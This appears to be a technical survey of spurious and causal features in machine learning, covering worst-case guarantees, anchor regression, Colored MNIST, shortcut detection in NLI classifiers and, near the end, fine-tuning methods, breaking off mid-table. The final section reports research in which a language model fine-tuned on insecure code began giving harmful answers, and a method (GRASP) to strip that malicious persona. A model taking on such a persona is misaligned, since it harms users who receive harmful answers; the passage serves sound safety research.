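Some features are stable without being causes, such as moonlight as a predictor of tides, or a reliable symptom, while some causes have effects that vary from place to place. Suppose workers in a second region wear masks, so that the illness there is Y = bX1 + N_Y, with b less than 1. The rule "predict X1", which uses only the cause and was correct in the first region, now has an error of 1 + (1 − b)². If the masks block all the dust, b is 0 and the error is 2, whereas predicting the average for everyone would have an error of 1.

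The ERM solution from the original clinic, (X1 + X2)/2, does much better in the region with masks. Its error is (2 + (1 − b)²)/4, or 0.75 when b = 0. The cough helps because it reflects how ill the patient is, whatever the reason. Restricting a model to causes therefore does not protect it when the label's own mechanism changes.

### The break-even point

Now suppose the illness mechanism stays the same and only s², the noise in the cough score, changes. Since X1 = Y − N_Y and X2 = Y + N2, the ERM rule misses the true severity by (N_Y − N2)/2. Its error is therefore (1 + s²)/4. The rule that uses only dust misses by N_Y, so its error is always 1.

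| s² in the new clinic | Error of the ERM rule | Error of the cause alone | Lowest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 (as in training) | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 9 | 2.5 | 1 | 0.9 |

The causal rule has a lower error than the ERM rule only if s² exceeds 3. If nothing changes, its error is twice that of the ERM rule, and the gap widens if nurses start to score coughs more carefully. If a fraction q of future patients come from clinics where s² is 9 and the rest from clinics like the original, the average error of the ERM rule is 0.5 + 2q. The causal rule is then better on average only if more than a quarter of patients come from the noisy clinics.

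*Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning* (Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2015) studies average performance in a similar linear model, where the strength of the link from the label to a symptom is drawn at random for each environment. If the strength averages zero, so that the symptom is as likely to rise with the illness as to fall, the rule that ignores the symptom has a lower average error than a model trained as usual on the pooled data. If the average is not zero, ignoring the symptom is better only once the strength varies enough. For real symptoms the average is usually not zero, because an illness rarely makes a symptom such as a cough less likely.

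### The guarantee behind the causal rule

The main argument for using only causes concerns the worst case. Let 𝓕 be a set of distributions that the model might meet, and consider the linear rule b that solves

min over b of max over F in 𝓕 of E_F[(Y − b·X)²]

This is called the minimax rule. If a linear causal model generates the data and 𝓕 contains every distribution that interventions on variables other than Y can produce, then the causal coefficients solve the problem. According to *Distributional Anchor Regression* (2021), the idea that causal models withstand arbitrarily strong disturbances to anything but the label goes back to work by the economist Trygve Haavelmo in 1943.

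The lung example shows why the theorem holds. If someone fills a clinic's cough column with random numbers, no rule can have an error below 1 there, because the column is useless and dust leaves N_Y unexplained. The causal rule has an error of exactly 1 in every clinic, so no rule has a better worst case.

Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues (2020), in *A causal framework for distribution generalization*, prove a version of this argument that also covers nonlinear models and hidden variables. The causal rule is a minimax solution if 𝓕 includes at least one intervention that makes the features independent of every hidden influence on the label, but it may not be the only one. Suppose the only possible change is that every patient takes a suppressant that holds the cough score at 0. The rule X1 + X2/3 then has an error of 1 with the suppressant, the same as the causal rule, but only 2/3 without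 it. For linear rules, the causal solution is the only one if the interventions can vary the features without limit in every direction.

Rojas-Carulla and colleagues prove a theorem about any set of features S whose relation to the label is the same in every training environment. If 𝓕 is the set of all distributions in which that relation still holds, subject to a technical restriction, then the best rule for the worst case uses only S. The theorem does not involve causes, but causal knowledge gives a reason to expect that the relation will hold in the next environment, which cannot be tested with the training data. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues call the assumption that it will hold a strong one, and believe that nothing useful can be proved about an unseen environment without a similar assumption.

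*Which Invariance Should We Transfer?* (2021) gives a counterexample in which a rule that uses all the stable mechanisms does worse in the worst case than one that ignores every feature. The following case has the same structure. One patient in ten is ill. A blood test is right 90% of the time, but only half the time for patients taking a certain drug. The rule assumes that taking the drug is unrelated to being ill. In a new clinic, all the ill patients take the drug and none of the healthy ones do. The rule gives every ill patient a 10% probability of illness, because their tests are uninformative, and gives 50% to healthy patients with false positives. Its squared error is about 0.104, compared with 0.09 for predicting 10% for everyone. *Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift* (2018) proves that a rule of this kind is minimax if it matches an ordinary prediction from some subset of the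 recorded features, which is not the case here.

The causal rule can also predict worse than ordinary regression when a hidden confounder shifts. In the earlier example, poverty H increases both dust exposure (X1 = H + N1) and illness (Y = X1 + H + N_Y). The causal coefficient of dust is 1 and the ordinary regression coefficient is 1.5. If poverty rises by t, the causal rule has an error of 2 + t², while the regression has an error of 1.5 + t²/4. The regression is better for every t because high dust exposure is partly a sign of poverty. *Anchor regression* (Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues, 2018) describes a similar model in which the true causal effect also predicted worse than ordinary regression at every size of shift.

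Knowing the causes also doesn't tell us what happens at values outside the training data. If no miner in the original clinic had a dust exposure above 3, the data cannot show whether an exposure of 6 does twice or ten times as much damage. Christiansen and colleagues prove that for flexible models, handling such values requires an assumption about how the causal function continues, for example in a straight line.

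### Compromises for bounded shifts

Clinics do not usually fill columns with random numbers. Suppose we are confident that s² will never exceed some limit S. The error of any rule that uses the cough grows with s², so the best rule for the worst case is the one that is optimal at s² = S:

(S·X1 + X2)/(1 + S)

For S = 4, this puts a weight of 0.8 on dust and 0.2 on the cough. Its error is 0.68 in a clinic like the original and 0.8 in the worst clinic allowed, both lower than the causal rule's error of 1. As S grows, the weight on the cough shrinks towards zero, so the causal rule is the limit when no clinic can be ruled out.

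The compromise depends on getting the limit roughly right. A rule tuned for S beats the causal rule until s² reaches 2S + 1, which is 9 for S = 4. Christiansen and colleagues prove more generally that a minimax rule's worst case is never worse than the causal rule's if the real changes are among those the analyst allowed for, but it can be worse if they are not. They also construct a model in which the hidden variable's influence can change so freely that any rule other than the causal one may be arbitrarily bad, and the analyst cannot tell how bad from the training data.

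### Anchor regression

Rothenhäusler and colleagues proposed a method that learns from the data which kinds of shift to guard against and lets the analyst choose their size. It needs an anchor A, meaning a recorded variable that none of the other variables influences, such as the clinic or the year. For a linear rule b, write P_A(Y − b·X) for the part of the prediction error that the anchor can predict. If the anchor is the clinic, this is simply the average error in each clinic. Anchor regression chooses the b that minimises

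E[(Y − b·X − P_A(Y − b·X))²] + γ · E[(P_A(Y − b·X))²]

The first term is the variation in the errors within clinics, and the second measures how far the clinics' average errors are from zero. With γ = 1 the two terms add up to the ordinary squared error, so the method is least squares. A larger γ penalises rules whose predictions are systematically too high in some clinics and too low in others.

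Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that this expression equals the worst squared error over all shifts that are in the same directions as those the anchor produced in training and up to √γ times as large. Choosing γ therefore means deciding how much larger future shifts might be than past ones.

In their main example, renamed here to fit the lung data, A is +1 in half the clinics and −1 in the rest, X is dust exposure and H is unrecorded poverty:

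X = A + H + N_X
Y = X + 2H + N_Y

The noise terms and H have variance 1. The causal effect of dust is 1, but poverty raises the least-squares coefficient to 5/3. Anchor regression gives a coefficient of (4 + γ)/(2 + γ). The table shows the squared error in a new place where dust exposure exceeds the training average by t.

| Rule | Coefficient | t = 0 | t = 1.8 | t = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0 (ignores differences between clinics) | 2 | 3.00 | 6.24 | 28.00 |
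| γ = 1 (least squares) | 1.67 | 3.22 | 4.66 | 14.33 |
| γ = 5 | 1.29 | 4.02 | 4.28 | 6.06 |
| γ → ∞ (causal effect) | 1 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

Least squares beats the causal rule for shifts smaller than 2, and the rule with γ = 5 beats the causal rule for shifts smaller than about 3.5. The only feature here is a cause of the illness, so the choice is how much of their confounded correlation to use.

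Anchor regression also applies to the cough. Suppose half the clinics score every cough one point too high and the other half one point too low. In the original lung model, it then gives weights of 0.8 and 0.2 with γ = 3. These are the same weights as the rule for s² up to 4, because extra noise in a score is a random shift.

As γ grows, the result approaches the causal effect only if the anchor affects the illness solely through the features. If clinics also differ in poverty, for example, the data no longer determine the causal effect. The guarantee still holds and also covers shifts in poverty, but it never covers a shift in a direction that the anchor did not produce in training.

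If nobody recorded an anchor, shrinking the coefficients towards zero may help a little. *Causal Regularization* (Janzing, 2019) showed that the penalties in ridge regression and LASSO, which normally prevent overfitting to small samples, can also bring coefficients closer to the causal ones even with unlimited data. The result assumes a very idealised model in which many hidden sources influence the features and the label through randomly chosen weights, so that confounding distorts the coefficients as sampling noise does. Cross-validation cannot set the size of the penalty, because the held-out patients are confounded in the same way as the others.

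### When the best rule is neither causal nor the ERM solution

Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization*, give an example with two training environments and a new one. Ten yes-or-no causes determine the label, except that a hidden variable flips it 20% of the time. A feature W indicates whether the label was flipped. It is almost perfectly accurate in training but no better than chance in the new environment. Another feature, Z, is an effect of the label. It takes the label's value 90% of the time and W's value otherwise.

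| Rule | First training environment | Second training environment | New environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| all ten causes and W | 1% wrong | 4% wrong | 49% wrong |
| the ten causes only | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Z only | 3% | 5% | 4% |

The causal rule is as stable as expected, but it is far from the most accurate. A rule that uses only Z, an effect of the label, has about a fifth of the causal rule's error in the new environment. Z is not perfectly stable, because W influences it and W changes. But Z copies the label 90% of the time, so the rule that uses it is wrong in at most 10% of cases, whatever happens to W.

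Jalaldoust and colleagues call this kind of reasoning partial transportability. The analyst supplies a causal graph and a list of the mechanisms that might differ in the new environment. The method then searches all the causal models that fit the training data and these assumptions, and finds the highest error that a given rule could have. For a binary feature and a binary label, the search is manageable because the label can respond to the feature in only four ways: it can match the feature, take the opposite value, always be 0, or always be 1. A second algorithm uses these bounds to look for the rule with the lowest worst-case error. Jalaldoust and colleagues thus ask how much harm a feature could do rather than whether it is spurious, but answering that still requires a causal graph.

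### Partial causal knowledge and a few new labels

A hospital can often label a few of its own patients before it relies on a model trained elsewhere. In *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026) ask when incomplete causal knowledge helps in this situation. They treat such knowledge as a list of feature sets that might be stable, and train one linear model on each with plentiful data from the old environment. They then use the few new labels to choose among these models.

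Their example is a disease with two causes and two symptoms. In the new environment, both causes and one of the symptoms shift by t, while the other symptom behaves as before. All noise terms have variance 1.

| Features used | Error in the new environment |
|---|---|
| both causes | 1 |
| both causes and the unshifted symptom | 1/2 |
| everything | 1/3 + t²/9 |

Using everything is best until t reaches about 1.2, after which the middle option is best. The purely causal model is never the best of the three, and a model that uses only some of the causes can do even worse. If the training environments differ only in the first cause, invariant causal prediction returns only that cause. This output is correct, but the error of a model that uses only the first cause grows without limit as the second cause shifts.

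In their theory, the number of labelled cases needed depends on the margin Δ, the difference in error between the best candidate and a worse one in the new environment. Kostin and colleagues prove that about log(M)/Δ labelled cases are enough to match the best of M candidates. This holds if the best candidate is close to optimal, data from the old environment are plentiful and there are enough new cases for the number of features. Picking the candidate with the lowest error on the new cases can instead take around 1/Δ² cases, far more when Δ is small. Their procedure trains a model on half of the new cases alone and discards candidates that disagree too much with it. If no candidate remains, the procedure uses that model. Otherwise, it uses the other half to average the remaining candidates and repeatedly discard those far from the average.

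They also prove a matching limit. With fewer than roughly 1/Δ labelled cases, no algorithm can reliably benefit from having the better of two candidates on the list. In some problems, any method has an excess error of at least Δ/8 with a probability that does not shrink towards zero.

In linear models, a shift of size t makes the error of every unstable candidate grow in proportion to t², so large shifts are easy to detect with few labels. Simulation results for the four-feature disease were consistent with this. After small shifts, the procedure kept the model that uses every feature. After large shifts, it found the best stable set with four or eight labelled cases, even when the list of candidates contained every possible feature set and so reflected no causal knowledge. Causal knowledge mattered most after medium shifts. With four labels, the procedure then did worse than the best stable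 model, and it did worst with the longest list.

Kostin and colleagues also tested the procedure on sensor recordings from a physical device and on the activity of ten human genes. In the gene data, invariant causal prediction accepted no feature set, probably because there are many hidden confounders, so the list had to include all 512 possible models. Citing Nastl and Hardt among others, Kostin and colleagues note that plain ERM often beats causal methods on realistic benchmarks. They explain that the training environments often do not determine the stable features, and that those features may predict poorly in the target environment.

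### The choice of environments

The usual objection to the stability definition is that whether a feature counts as spurious depends on a list of environments that someone has to write. Adding a clinic with a different s² makes the cough spurious, and adding the region with masks makes dust spurious. Even moonlight becomes a spurious predictor of tides if the list includes cloudy nights. A complete list would not help because, as Bell and Wang pointed out, it would make every feature spurious.

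This objection applies less strongly to the causal definition, but it still applies because P(Y | do(X = x)) always refers to some population. In a region where masks block all the dust, changing the exposure does not change anyone's illness, so any remaining correlation between exposure and illness, perhaps through poverty, is spurious on the causal definition too.

Defenders of stability reply that a named list can at least be tested. The cough's regression coefficient falls from 2/3 at s² = 1 to 1/3 at s² = 4. With 100 patients from each clinic, that drop is about five standard errors, so a routine test would almost certainly detect it.

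A stability test covers only the sampled environments. If 20 clinics chosen at random all show the same relation, up to 14% of clinics of that kind could still differ, at 95% confidence. This guarantee is modest, but anyone can check it, and it clearly doesn't extend to clinics of a different kind. A causal claim about the same clinics would be stronger, but it would depend on a causal graph that may not be testable with the data. I would be wary of either claim without a description of where the model is meant to work.

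### When people respond to the model

Deploying a model can create a new environment. If a bank's model rewards some feature, applicants have a reason to change it, and past records may not show this behavior because nobody had that reason before. *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* (Góis, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem. In its example, income helps determine whether an applicant repays a loan, while education predicts repayment only because both depend on an unrecorded social background.

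Suppose that applicants repay if their income plus any help from their family is at least 40, and that this help, which the bank cannot see, is either 0 or 10. The bank then cannot tell whether applicants with incomes between 30 and 40 will repay. If it lends to everyone with an income of at least 40, and applicants are able and willing to raise their incomes by 10 to get a loan, all the applicants in this range move up to 40 and repay. Those who still fall short would not have repaid anyway, so the bank makes no errors. If the bank rewarded education instead, applicants could spend the same effort on a certificate that does not improve their ability to repay.

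Góis and colleagues prove that if the ambiguous region is bounded in this way and people can make enough effort, some classifier based only on causes makes no errors after people adapt. This remains true if people later try even harder. In simulations, the best classifier put less weight on the spurious feature as the possible effort grew, and eventually none. Classifiers that used the spurious feature failed when people made more effort than the designers had expected.

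The result depends on people actually changing the cause. An applicant who forges a payslip changes the recorded income but not the ability to repay. The guarantee is also weaker without the bounded region. A causal classifier's loss then has an upper limit, while the loss of a classifier with spurious features may not. However, the causal classifier still loses any information the spurious features carry about the hidden variable. Góis and colleagues add that stricter causal rules can leave applicants worse off in the short term, because fewer get loans, and better off in the long term if defaulting is costly enough.

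### Using unstable features after adapting them

The choice between keeping and dropping the cough assumes that the rule stays fixed after training. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* shows that a model can sometimes relearn how to use an unstable feature in a new environment without new labels. For this to work, the stable feature must predict the label at least slightly better than chance, and the stable and unstable features must be independent of each other among cases with the same label.

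Take two equally common labels, + and −, and a stable feature that matches the label 75% of the time. An unstable feature matched it 95% and 70% of the time in two training environments, but matches it only 10% of the time in the new one. The method first guesses each new label from the stable feature. Among the new cases where the unstable feature is +, it finds that 30% of the guesses are +. If p is the true share of + labels among these cases, then

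0.75p + 0.25(1 − p) = 0.3

and so p = 0.1. The unstable feature now points the wrong way nine times out of ten, which makes it very informative once the model reverses it. The last step combines the evidence from both features, and the resulting rule is right 90% of the time, although the guesses it learned from were right only 75% of the time.

In an experiment with these numbers, ERM scored 9.9%, invariant risk minimisation 74.9% and the adaptive method 89.2%. On PACS, the set of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, the adaptive method averaged about 81% across the four styles, compared with 78% for ERM. On Camelyon17, a medical dataset, all the methods performed about equally well once properly tuned. The hardest part in practice is obtaining a stable predictor with accurate probabilities, and any mistake about which features are stable carries over to the adaptive method.

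The lung example meets the independence condition, because dust and cough are unrelated among equally ill patients. If the mechanism of the illness is the same at a new clinic, the variance of X2 − X1 there is 1 + s², so the clinic can work out its own s² from dust and cough records without diagnosing anyone. It can then use the best weights for that s², which give an error of s²/(1 + s²). This is lower than the causal rule's error of 1, however noisy the cough becomes.

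## Experiments that change the feature on purpose

Researchers can apply the causal definition directly by recolouring a digit, rotating an image or replacing a word, though they can't experiment this way with dust in people's lungs. After changing the feature, they have to decide what to measure.

Suppose someone edits a photograph of a cow so that the grass becomes sand. A person can judge whether the animal is still a cow, which measures the effect of the grass on the label. Running a trained classifier on both versions measures its effect on the model. For a feature A with values 0 and 1, let X(0) and X(1) be the two versions of an input, and let f be the model's predicted probability that the label is 1. Then

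effect on the label = P(Y = 1 | do(A = 1)) − P(Y = 1 | do(A = 0))
effect on the model = E[f(X(1)) − f(X(0))]

The causal definition concerns only the feature's effect on the label. Experimenters more often measure its effect on the model because that is easier. They can run a classifier on a million edited inputs overnight, but to measure the effect on the label they need new labels for the edited inputs or knowledge of how the labels arose.

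| | Changing the feature changes the prediction | Changing the feature leaves the prediction alone |
|---|---|---|
| It changes the label | the model uses a relevant feature | the model misses a relevant feature |
| It leaves the label alone | the model uses a spurious feature | the model ignores a spurious feature |

### Colored MNIST

If experimenters add the feature themselves, nobody has to relabel anything. Arjovsky and colleagues did this when they made Colored MNIST from MNIST.

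1. Give the digits 0 to 4 the label 0, and the digits 5 to 9 the label 1.
2. Flip the label of each image with probability 25%.
3. Colour the image red if the label is 1 and green if it is 0, but use the wrong colour 20% of the time in one training environment, 10% in the other and 90% in the test environment.

The order of the steps fixes the causal graph as digit → label → colour. Repainting a finished image would not change its label, so colour is an anti-causal feature, like the cough. The label noise limits any rule based on the digit to 75% accuracy. A rule based on colour averages 85% accuracy in training but only 10% in the test environment. The table gives average accuracies over ten runs, with the ideal rule for comparison.

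| Method | Training environments | Test environment |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Ideal rule that ignores colour | 75% | 75% |

ERM relied mostly on colour. Its training accuracy is above 85%, the most that any rule based on digit and colour could achieve on new images from the training environments, so it must also have memorised some of the label noise. IRM did far better in the test environment. Its accuracy was still about four points lower there than in training, compared with half a point for the greyscale model, which suggests IRM used colour a little.

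Colour was designed to have no effect on the label and an unstable relation to it, so it is spurious on both definitions. A good test score therefore cannot show whether a method dropped colour because it has no effect or because it is unstable. IRM relies only on instability, so it would have had no basis for dropping colour if colour had been wrong 20% of the time in both training environments.

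Kamath and colleagues also tried versions in which colour, instead of the digit, had the stable relation to the label. A method based on stability should keep the colour there. The practical form of IRM failed more visibly in these versions than in those with a stable digit, so these experiments don't compare the definitions cleanly either.

Arjovsky and colleagues might not see the overlap as a flaw, because they regard invariance as the main feature of causation. Their example is the ideal gas law, PV = nRT. It is hard to say which of pressure, volume and temperature causes the others, but the relation between them holds across experiments.

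### When ERM picks up a planted feature

*Spurious Correlations and Where to Find Them* plants spurious features in data to study what makes ERM rely on them. Two binary variables, A and B, jointly produce an input X, and the model has to predict A from X. A also influences B, so B is a good predictor of A in observational samples even though it has no effect on A. In interventional samples, the experimenter sets B independently of A, so B no longer predicts A. The drop in accuracy from observational to interventional test samples therefore indicates how much the model relies on B, the spurious feature.

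The results depended on how hard it was to predict A from its effects on the input. When a straight line was enough to predict A, ordinary ERM used the right boundary until about 99% of the training samples were observational. A variant that never mixed observational and interventional samples in the same training batch needed only 1% interventional data.

In the next task, the correct boundary for A was complicated, and the traces of B gave an easier rule. Networks relied on B more as the boundary became more complicated, but larger networks relied on it less. In the last task, the values of A overlapped in the input, so A's own traces were not always enough to determine its value. Larger networks relied on B more in this task, especially when there were few interventional samples.

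These were small networks on toy data, so figures such as 99% may not hold in other settings. The reversal for larger networks makes sense, though. Extra capacity helps when a perfect rule exists but is hard to learn. If the causal feature alone can't predict some cases, as with dust in the lung data, a larger network is also better at getting the missing information from the spurious feature.

The experiment also measured whether the network's internal features for A and B were dependent in interventional samples. In the tasks with complicated boundaries, the features were strongly dependent whenever accuracy fell, but in simpler versions they could be strongly dependent without any fall in accuracy. A network can therefore contain information about a spurious feature without using it to predict.

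### Estimating the effect on the label

In planted experiments, the designers know that the planted feature has no effect on the label. In *Causal Effect Regularization*, Kumar, Deshpande and Sharma propose a two-stage method, AutoACER, for cases where the effect is unknown. It needs a record of each suspect attribute in the training data, such as the race of a tweet's author, and a way to produce a version of each input with that attribute changed.

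1. Estimate the effect of each attribute a on the label. Call the estimate TE_a.
2. Train the classifier to minimise its usual loss plus R · Σ_a (f(x) − f(x′) − TE_a)², where x and x′ are versions of an input that differ in attribute a, and R sets the strength of the penalty.

The first stage estimates the attribute's effect on the label, and the second trains the model so that the attribute's effect on its predictions matches that estimate. The penalty pushes the two predictions together if the estimate is zero, or toward a difference of 0.3 if the estimate is 0.3. Nobody has to choose a threshold below which an attribute counts as spurious.

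Kumar and colleagues prove that the first stage can work in two situations. In one, the input alone determines how annotators label it, as when people label a tweet after reading only its text. Then

P(Y | do(A = a)) = Σ_x P(Y | X = x) P(X = x | do(A = a)).

One edits the texts and predicts how annotators would label the results. In the other situation, a hidden variable may link the attributes to one another, but the records include every attribute that affects the label. One can then estimate an attribute's effect by comparing examples that match on all the other attributes, without knowing in advance which of them are causes. In general, one cannot identify the effect if a hidden variable influences both the attribute and the label. The method also has no guarantee when the label causes the input, as when the label is a disease and the input is its symptoms.

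The table shows estimates for attributes that should have no effect. The columns give how often the attribute agreed with the variable it was correlated with, where 50% means no correlation.

| Dataset | 50% | 70% | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic text, common cause recorded | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Synthetic text, common cause hidden | 0.06 | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| Digits, some of them rotated | −0.01 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.31 |
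| Tweets, by the author's race | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.37 |

The true effect is zero in the first three datasets. For the tweets it is unknown, but Kumar and colleagues expect it to be zero because changing the author's race should not change the sentiment. The errors grow with the correlation, even where the effect is identifiable in theory. At 99% agreement, very few examples show the attribute apart from what it usually accompanies, so the estimates are worst in the datasets where using the spurious attribute would help ERM most.

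The trained classifiers did better than expected from these estimates. Switching the spurious attribute changed AutoACER's predictions less than ERM's on all three kinds of data. Kumar and colleagues measured accuracy under a shift by averaging it over the examples where the attribute agreed with the label and those where it did not. By this measure, AutoACER was more accurate than ERM on the synthetic text with a hidden cause and about as accurate on the digits and tweets.

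A rival method had the highest average accuracy under a shift on the tweets. It added edited tweets to the training data with their labels unchanged, which should teach a model to ignore race. But the resulting model's predictions depended on race even more than ERM's did. Accuracy under a shift is therefore an unreliable substitute for directly measuring a feature's effect on the model. Kumar and colleagues leave the reason for the discrepancy to future work.

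The AutoACER paper explains the method's tolerance of bad estimates with a theorem about linear classifiers. In the theorem's simplified version of the method, each attribute's weight incurs a penalty proportional to 1/|TE|, where TE is the attribute's estimated effect. If the estimates are 0.29 for a cause and 0.05 for a spurious attribute, the penalties are about 3.4 and 20, which pushes the classifier toward using the cause. With one attribute of each kind, the best classifier gives the spurious one zero weight as long as the cause has the larger estimated effect in absolute value.

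The theorem does not explain the result for the synthetic text with a hidden cause. The real cause had an effect of 0.29, which the method estimated almost exactly. At 90% agreement, however, the method estimated an effect of 0.58 for the spurious attribute, wrongly ranking it above the real cause, and the classifier still relied on that attribute less than ERM did. Kumar and colleagues also deliberately supplied false effects above 0.5 and still found little reliance over a wide range of R. A classifier that matched such a target exactly would have changed its predictions by more than 0.5 when the attribute changed, so the robustness they observed cannot have come from matching the estimate.

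A feature can also have an average effect of zero even though the label depends on it. In the digit dataset, each image shows a 3 or a 4 in red or green, and apart from added noise, changing either the digit or the colour always flips the label between 0 and 1. If both digits are equally common, changing the colour raises the label as often as it lowers it, so the colour's average effect is zero. AutoACER's penalty would then push the model to ignore the colour, which it needs for every image. For this dataset, Kumar and colleagues report effect estimates only for the rotation.

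### Necessary and sufficient words

With text, a person can often tell from a single example whether an edit changes the label. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* uses a pair of sentences from MNLI, where each pair is labeled by whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The first sentence is "The differential compounds to a hefty sum over time", and the second is "The differential will not grow". The pair is a contradiction, but it stops being one if "not" is replaced with "also".

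The paper turns its tests of necessity and sufficiency into probabilities for a label y. The probability of necessity (PN) concerns replacing the feature with something else that fits the sentence:

PN = P(label after replacement ≠ y | feature present, label y)

The probability of sufficiency (PS) concerns adding the feature:

PS = P(label after addition = y | feature absent, label not y)

The probability of necessity and the probability of sufficiency (PS) are both averages over the sentences in which the feature could occur. The word "not" is often necessary for a contradiction but seldom sufficient, since adding it to an arbitrary sentence pair need not create a contradiction. A director's name in a film review is neither necessary nor sufficient for the review's label. The paper defines a feature's spuriousness as 1 − PS, which makes both the name and "not" spurious. The causal definition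 doesn't count "not" as spurious, because changing the word changes the label.

To measure necessity, the researchers had a language model fill in replacements for the feature and then labelled the edited examples themselves. They estimated necessity at 0.8 for negation, 0.7 for high word overlap between the two sentences, and 0 for punctuation. They used a random sample of only 20 examples, and 16 changed labels out of 20 would be compatible with a true value between about 0.56 and 0.94. Labelling a larger sample by hand would take more work. A classifier could label the edited sentences instead, but the estimates would then reflect that classifier's behaviour, and it may have the same faults as the model under study.

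The distinction matters for training. In one experiment, researchers added two exclamation marks to the end of a quarter of the MNLI pairs, and 90% of the marked pairs had the label "neutral". They then balanced the data so that the marks no longer predicted the label. RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, did about equally well on pairs with and without the marks, even after training on only one of these groups. But when they balanced the data for word overlap, models trained on pairs with high overlap did badly on pairs with low overlap, particularly when the first sentence implied the second. These low-overlap pairs often require different knowledge, for example that someone who lives in northern Canada lives in a cold place.

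Erasing the features from the network's internal representation produced the same contrast. Removing information about punctuation lowered accuracy only a little, but removing information about overlap lowered it a lot.

A model's reliance on a necessary feature is also harder to measure. Removing the feature may change the correct label, so researchers cannot simply remove it and expect the same prediction. Instead, they collect examples that share the feature but have different labels, and the result depends on which examples they choose. RoBERTa was right on 93.6% of MNLI pairs with high word overlap where the first sentence does not imply the second, but on only 56.2% of similar pairs from HANS, a test set built to expose reliance on overlap. Some of that gap may come from unfamiliar grammar in HANS, such as the passive voice.

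### Finding shortcuts that a model uses

All these experiments start with a list of features suspected of being spurious. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates the search for these features and then tests whether a particular model relies on them. Ravuru and Srivastava applied the method to BERT and RoBERTa models trained on MNLI.

1. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns. It writes each one as a line of code that returns true or false for any example.
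2. The pipeline removes faulty and duplicate patterns and keeps those that correlate with a label in two separate parts of the data. This reduced 625 candidates to 10.
3. For each remaining pattern, the pipeline looks at examples where the pattern is present but the correct label is not the one it usually accompanies. It checks whether the classifier predicts the usual label there too often.
4. GPT-4o rewrites examples to remove the pattern while preserving the label. The code confirms that the pattern is gone, and a second language model, Qwen3-32B, checks the meaning. The pipeline then measures how far the classifier's probability for the usual label falls.

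BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa on six. Removing high word overlap lowered the predicted probability of "implies" by 11 to 15 percentage points, depending on how overlap was measured. Three patterns associated with contradiction affected BERT but not RoBERTa, although both models were trained on the same data, so the correlation in the data was not enough to predict which patterns a model would use.

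The pattern with the strongest correlation failed the test for both models. It combines a word such as "always" in the first sentence with one such as "never" in the second, and the odds of a contradiction are ten times as high when it is present. The models may still use it, because its average effect was a fall of 7.4 points, larger than for some patterns that passed. It occurs in only about 1% of contradictions, so the test may have had too few examples.

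UNMASK measures the effect on the model while trying to hold the label fixed, so its results on negation do not conflict with the high probability of necessity. GPT-4o has to edit the text while preserving the contradiction, for instance replacing "will not grow" with "will stay the same". BERT's confidence in "contradiction" fell by about eight points after such edits, which suggests that the model relied partly on the negation words themselves.

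In film reviews, the search found words such as "excellent" and "stupid", which correlate strongly with sentiment. None of the 13 patterns that could be tested had a significant effect on BERT. Ravuru and Srivastava present this as the correct outcome, because such words are part of what the task measures. But replacing "excellent" with other praise preserves the sentiment, so the result shows only that BERT did not depend on those particular words. It could still rely heavily on praise in general.

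On a dataset of online comments labelled as toxic or not, the pattern with the largest effect was insults such as "idiot". Removing them lowered the predicted probability of toxicity by about 67 percentage points. But insults are part of what makes a comment toxic, so a good classifier should use them. The pipeline can show that a classifier uses a pattern, but someone has to judge whether the pattern matters to the label.

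In an audit of 100 accepted edits, 94 preserved the correct label. But the edits may also change other properties of the text, and the pipeline often removes several patterns at once, so the measured fall is an upper limit on what one pattern contributes.

The patterns were still useful for retraining. Ravuru and Srivastava used them to divide the training data into groups and reduce the correlations. With the best method for this task, BERT's accuracy on HANS rose from about 52% to 65%, and RoBERTa's from 74% to 79%. On the toxic comments, BERT's accuracy in its worst group rose from 59% to 72%. An earlier method that relied on people to label the groups had reached 70%.

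### Removing a spurious correlation during fine-tuning

A language model can also learn a trait that no single word in its training data expresses. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model on insecure computer code, and it began to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. The code examples came from a prompt that asked for hidden vulnerabilities, as if from a malicious programmer. When the researchers kept the insecure code but presented it as educational material, the harmful answers did not appear.

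In *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026) explain this as a spurious correlation between the task (writing insecure code) and the persona (a malicious programmer). The data curator's intention causes both, so they occur together in every example. The paper's method, GRASP, tries to teach the task without the persona and needs no persona labels.

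It begins with ordinary fine-tuning, using a technique called LoRA that learns a small update to each of many weight matrices. For each update, GRASP finds the direction that accounts for most of the change, which is the matrix uvᵀ formed from its top singular vectors u and v. It then discards the update and fine-tunes again from the original model. This time it removes the part of every gradient g that points in that direction:

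g ← g − ⟨g, uvᵀ⟩ uvᵀ

The original model may already use this direction for legitimate purposes, so GRASP leaves the model's existing weights unchanged and only prevents training from adding to them.

The method assumes that the persona pushes the weights in the same direction in every example, while the task is varied and pushes them in many directions. It also assumes that the persona is less probable than the task under the original model, and so produces larger gradients. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues prove that, under these assumptions, the direction the method finds matches the persona's, with an error that shrinks as the task becomes more varied. For example, if the task's average gradient is a fifth as large as the persona's and is spread equally over 16 directions, then with unlimited data the match is at least 1 − 2 × 0.2/√16 = 0.9, where 1 is perfect.

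They tested GRASP on three fine-tuning tasks.

| Training data | Unwanted trait | Ordinary fine-tuning | GRASP | Task performance, ordinary and GRASP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
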